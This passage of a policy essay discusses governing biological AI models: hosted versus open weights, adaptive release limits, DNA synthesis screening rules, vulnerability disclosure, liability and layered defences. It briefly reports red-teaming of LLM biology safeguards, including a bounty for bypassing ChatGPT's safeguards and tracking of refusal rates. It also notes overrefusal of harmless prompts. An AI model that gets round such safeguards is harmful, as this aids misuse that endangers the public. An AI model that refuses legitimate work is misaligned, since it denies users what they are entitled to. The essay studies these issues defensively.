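A small example shows why reversibility matters. Suppose a technology brings 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it is harmful and also does 3 units of damage in each. Using it for one period loses 0.2 units on average. If people learn during the first period whether it is harmful, and can stop if it is, they gain 1 unit in the second period in the 60% of cases where it is safe. Their average gain over both periods is then 0.4 units. If they can't stop, they lose 0.4 units on average.

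Developers who host a model can learn from how people use it and still withdraw it. Gans's results therefore favour opening a hosted service early and to many users, which is different from publishing the weights early. Gans also observes that laboratory tests work less well when a technology's effects depend on how people respond to it. This applies to misuse, because a test of the model can't show what its users will want to do.

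However, developers can't learn everything from hosting a model. If Google DeepMind had only offered AlphaFold 2's structure predictions through a server, it would never have learned that researchers could turn the model into BindCraft, because they needed the weights to do it. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier considers the extreme case in which only the irreversible step produces any information, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. The argument for waiting can then disappear. A developer in that position is better off asking trusted outside groups to try altering the model before deciding whether to release it, since this produces some of the same information without a public release.

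Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning and allow for side effects that appear only with time, however many people use the technology. They conclude that when a regulator doesn't know what a company knows or wants, the safest policy is an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator caps how far the technology can grow in each period and changes the cap as evidence arrives. They also show that, under their assumptions, this is the only such policy the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

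A developer could limit how fast access to a hosted model grows by admitting more users, or allowing more kinds of request, every few months. This isn't possible with open weights, because anyone can use them as soon as they are released. The nearest equivalent is to publish a small version first and keep the larger ones on a server, as EvolutionaryScale did with ESM3.

### Steering the benefits

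All of these approaches take a model's benefits as given and ask how much risk to accept for them. In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, Lu and Lewis (2025) see this as a limitation of the whole dual-use debate. It leads policymakers to add up total risks and total benefits, then look for ways to reduce the worst risks without losing too many of the benefits. They pay less attention to which benefits they want and whether anyone is working on them.

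Companies have little reason to develop new antibiotics or treatments for extremely rare diseases, even with excellent AI tools. Lu and Lewis want governments to fund this work directly and to back projects as ambitious as the Human Genome Project. One proposal is to collect and sequence the non-human life on US public lands to train new models. They also recommend that governments look for uses of AI that could advance faster with help, train people in both biology and computer science, and provide central testing so that developers don't each have to invent their own tests. Edward You, who worked on biosecurity policy at the FBI, argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that people should give AI's protective uses at least as much attention as its threats.

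This doesn't settle whether to publish a particular model, and Lu and Lewis accept that hard choices about biosecurity will remain. Some public spending could even add to the risk, since the data that help a model find antibiotics may improve its other abilities. But steering can make the choice easier. In the worked example, if a government paid for better hosting and raised its value from 6 units a year to 9, long-term hosting would become the better choice without anyone having to agree on a new estimate of the danger. Scientists would lose only 1 unit a year compared with open weights. Researchers who object to restrictions mainly because they have no good alternative might also come to accept them.

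Lu and Lewis also want the public to take part in the hard choices through discussions with scientists and technologists. The people who gain most from a release are often not those who would suffer from a late harm. A structural biologist benefits this year, while an outbreak in 2035 could kill people who have never heard of the model. Public discussion is too slow to decide on individual models when rivals can rebuild them in four months, but it could settle general questions in advance, such as how much annual pandemic risk people would accept in return for faster medical research.

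## What can be done once a model is out?

A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But if the weights are open, protection has to come from outside the model, for example from companies that screen DNA orders or hospitals that notice outbreaks early.

### Changing a hosted model after launch

Developers change their hosted models after launch, sometimes a lot. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives results from repeated runs of one biology test on LLMs from ten developers. The test has 542 prompts written by specialists. Some are hazardous requests that a model should refuse from an unverified user, and others are harmless or borderline requests that it should answer.

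Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46% of the hazardous prompts in one run and 74% in a later one. Almost all the later refusals came from a filter around the model, so Google had probably added or tightened a safeguard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. That is close to an ideal correction, because it made the model much more useful to legitimate users with almost no benefit to anyone with bad intentions.

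Safeguards can also weaken. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the hazardous prompts in early October but only about 80% a month later, so the share it did not refuse rose by nearly three-quarters. Most of the other models hardly changed.

Developers usually publish safeguard results only at launch, so the results can be out of date within weeks. A government that allows a model because of its safeguards needs someone to keep testing them, preferably someone other than the developer. SecureBio's prompts cover only LLMs, not hosted protein or genome models.

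Hosts can also pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service describes an OpenAI competition with a reward of up to $50,000 for a general way around ChatGPT's biology safeguards. OpenAI can fix any weakness the winner finds, whereas the developer of an open model could fix one only in its next version.

### Checking orders for DNA

The best remaining chance to stop misuse of an open model comes when someone tries to turn a design into a physical object. Many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, which make the molecule from a sequence the laboratory sends. Companies that screen their orders use software to look for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and they confirm who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. If either check raises a concern, staff can ask for more information, refuse the order or report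 it.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls synthesis the key point for intercepting misuse. Screening at this point is especially useful against delayed harms because the supplier doesn't need to know which model produced a design or when that model came out. The same check covers a design from Evo 2, a future model, or a textbook.

Screening does not help with every harm. A legitimate laboratory can pass both checks and still have an accident. Screening also does not affect models that design chemicals, or the errors researchers make when they rely on a wrong prediction.

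Companies started screening long before governments required it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to concern over a 2002 experiment in which scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Screening software followed in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. A federal framework from 2024 would have made screening a condition of research funding. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage of the federal framework was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the federal framework within 90 days.

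### The US policy of November 2026

The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. It is called the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory.

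To qualify, a supplier must send orders through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains researchers in compliance, says the Department of Health and Human Services will publish a list of approved suppliers. A laboratory can then check the list.

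The biggest change from the 2024 framework is that oversight no longer relies mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both screening services and suppliers. The rules for benchtop machines are also stricter. A machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

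A university that commits a violation can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally, although their staff will have to do the work. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (*China Science Daily*) that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that biosafety officers will have much more to do.

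The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, and they will take full effect in October 2027. NIST has much to finish by then, and its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". 王 reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told *Science* the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but that NIST might not get the money. If NIST falls behind, laboratories could reach the deadline with few approved suppliers to choose from.

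The policy requires little of AI model developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy makes suppliers and their customers responsible, and not necessarily those who build the design tools.

### Buyers outside the policy

The main public criticism is that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. By one estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. As with the July research policy, people planning deliberate harm are especially likely to fall outside the rules, so the gap probably matters more than one would expect from that percentage.

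The policy may still protect some of this market indirectly, because a supplier that serves both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone. Esvelt hopes this will happen. But NTI points out that nothing requires this, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Responsible companies then have to compete with others that save money by skipping it.

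Only Congress can readily close the gap. NTI wants it to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier, whoever the buyer is. A law would also be harder for a later administration to undo. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that in June, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening.

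Major US synthesis companies support legislation that would require screening across the whole market. They have a commercial interest in it, since many of them already screen and a law would impose the same cost on their competitors. Mehta and Hopkins also support requirements, but warn that rules can favour large companies, which find compliance easier. They recommend clear public standards and more independent screening services, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

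Other governments have gone in different directions.

| Place | Approach to screening | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Required for purchases by recipients of federal life sciences funding | Phased start, full force in October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance for suppliers and users | Published in October 2024 |
| European Union | Required for every business that makes or sells nucleic acids there, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |
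| New Zealand | Required, with details left to regulators | Bill stalled over provisions on genetic modification |

China has no national policy on screening, but some of its large suppliers, including BGI, belong to an international industry group whose members commit to screen. US rules can influence foreign suppliers that want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, and that US requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That estimate fits a law covering the whole US market better than the current policy, because drug companies are among the largest buyers and much of their spending is private.

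Elsewhere, few suppliers appear to screen orders. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and large suppliers are more likely to screen, so the share of orders screened is probably much higher than 10%. Zakaria and colleagues attribute many of the gaps to cost and a lack of national rules, not to opposition. They would start with basic checks and raise the standard over time, because small suppliers in poorer countries might give up if everyone had to adopt the most advanced methods at once.

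*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers, who place nearly all the orders.

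### Disclosing a weakness safely

Screening has to improve as AI does. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that they had found and helped patch a weakness in screening software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how they disclosed it, and the disclosure method could be useful well beyond this case.

The project began in late 2023, and the researchers kept it confidential while they worked on a fix with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. They published only after synthesis companies had widely adopted the fix. Computer security specialists often do the same, keeping a flaw secret until users can install a patch.

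The researchers still had to decide how much to publish. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted to withhold anything that might help an attacker.

They decided to publish the paper and place the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Anyone who wants access must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of experts reviews the request. IBBIS sorts the material into several tiers by hazard. Approved users sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality requirement.

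The arrangement also provides for the distant future, which few release plans do. IBBIS can lift restrictions when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft paid for an endowment meant to fund the programme permanently, a guarantee that most managed access to models lacks.

According to Microsoft, this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information. The drawback is that scientists must get a committee's approval before they can check the full result. Researchers objected to a more severe restriction when *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code.

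Delaying publication is most useful when defenders can fix the problem, as they could here and can with the encryption weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026. But if researchers discovered that a popular open model had a dangerous ability, no one could repair the copies. The researchers could warn DNA suppliers and health agencies privately before publishing, but they might also have to consider whether to publish the details at all.

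### Noticing harm and tracing it

Under the new US policy, screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. NIST will standardise the deadlines and procedures. Investigators could then see patterns across many suppliers, which no single company can do.

The eight-year minimum for keeping records affects whether investigators can trace delayed harms. If a laboratory buys DNA in November 2027 and in 2034 investigators connect it with an outbreak, the supplier should still have the order, but by 2037 the supplier may have deleted it. Eight years is probably enough for most deliberate attacks, since an attacker has little reason to store the material for a decade, but it could be too short for a harm that scientists are slow to recognise.

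Reporting is less consistent for the models themselves. Anthropic could detect the cases it disclosed in September because it hosts its models. Reports about misuse of an open model would have to come from laboratories, DNA suppliers or doctors, who may not know that anyone used AI. A registry of accidents and near misses, like the one GovAI proposes, would therefore be more informative if laboratories routinely recorded which models they used in designing an experiment.

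Sherwood-Randall and colleagues devote a chapter of their August 2026 report to attribution, working out who was responsible for a biological event. They treat it partly as a deterrent, since people may be less willing to cause harm if they expect investigators to find them. The prospect of being identified would not deter someone who doesn't care about getting caught, and it has no effect on accidents nobody foresaw.

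### Who could be liable

Someone harmed years after a release could try to sue the developer. They would have to show that the model contributed to the harm, but the molecule that hurt them contains no record of the software used to design it. The developer could blame the user, the laboratory or the DNA supplier. In an ordinary negligence case, the developer would be liable only for failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger, so the victim would probably lose if the harm was truly hard to foresee.

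Each of these problems gets worse with time. Witnesses forget, companies delete records, and a start-up may have closed. Many legal systems also set deadlines for bringing a claim, although some count only from when the victim could have discovered the harm. The $500 limit in Google's AlphaGenome terms generally doesn't bind a stranger injured by someone's use of the model, because the contract is between Google and the user.

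Courts have dealt with harms that appeared late and could have come from any of several sources. American doctors prescribed a synthetic hormone called DES to pregnant women from the 1940s until 1971, and some of the women's daughters developed cancer many years later. Often nobody could tell which company had made a particular mother's pills. In 1980, California's Supreme Court allowed victims to recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. That solution worked because the pills were essentially the same. It would be harder to apply to AI models, because they differ in what they can do and download counts are weak evidence of which one an attacker used.

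Legislators could change liability rules in advance. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposed strict liability for the most capable general-purpose systems, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. For somewhat less capable systems, courts would presume negligence unless the developer proved otherwise. The institute also proposed joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties.

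Suppose a court finds a laboratory 60% responsible for $50 million of damage, a DNA supplier 30% and a model's developer 10%. If the laboratory and the supplier are bankrupt, the victims would ordinarily get $5 million from the developer. Under joint and several liability, they could get all $50 million.

This is better for the victims, but it could ruin a university group that published a model for free. Such groups might stop releasing models, including harmless ones, because they couldn't predict which release would lead to a lawsuit. The institute's stricter rules would cover only general-purpose AI. Specialised systems, including most protein and genome models, would stay under the existing legal standards of their own fields.

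Liability is more promising for moderate harms that investigators can trace, such as a laboratory accident involving a hosted model, than for a pandemic. A pandemic could do trillions of dollars of damage, far more than any developer could pay. The threat of a lawsuit in 2036 is also a weak incentive for a research group whose members will have moved to other jobs by then. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues include an appendix on liability for the biological risks of AI models, but most of their report is about preventing, detecting and withstanding biological threats.

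### Defences that work whatever the cause

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call their approach "deterrence by resilience". A country that can detect an outbreak early, treat the sick and keep its economy running suffers less from an attack, so attackers have less reason to target it. The same preparations work against natural viruses, laboratory accidents and weapons designed with AI, so nobody has to foresee which model will cause harm.

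Early detection is valuable because infections can multiply quickly. If cases double every five days, health officials who notice an outbreak 20 days sooner face one-sixteenth as many cases when they begin to respond. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that COVID-19 exposed failures in existing monitoring, and recommend systems that run continuously instead of starting in an emergency.

Detection saves few lives unless people can act on it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, considers DNA screening necessary but only one of many tools. She wants more money for vaccine development and hospital preparedness ahead of the next pandemic, whether it is natural or man-made.

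The case for this spending depends very little on the disputed estimates of AI risk. Suppose that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2% annual chance of arising naturally and a further 0.1% chance of arising through misuse of AI. A programme that cut deaths from such pandemics by a tenth would save an average of about 54,000 lives a year from natural pandemics and 2,700 from AI misuse.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the US biosecurity system is structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat. At the border, for example, agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026).

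Since every defence has flaws, researchers at RAND and elsewhere argue for using several at once. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a January workshop where 22 specialists developed measures for different points between an AI model and a biological disaster. They also identified how each measure might fail and what it would cost. Zakaria and colleagues, of RAND, IBBIS and the screening organisation SecureDNA, compare layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, where a threat gets through only if the holes line up. Their layers include controls on AI design tools, DNA screening, customer checks, export licences, laboratory safety rules and disease surveillance.

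If three layers of defense each stop half of all dangerous attempts, and they fail independently, one attempt in eight gets through. If an open model then doubles the number of attempts, adding a fourth such layer would bring the number of successes back to where it was, even though nobody could recall the model. A government can therefore offset some of the risk from past releases with imperfect measures, as long as it adds them in time.

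The figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much the real layers stop. The layers may also fail together, because many of those in the United States depend on federal money. Mehta and Hopkins report that staff and budget cuts have already stalled important biosecurity work at the Department of Health and Human Services. The same department is supposed to publish the list of approved DNA suppliers, so further cuts could weaken screening and outbreak preparedness at once.
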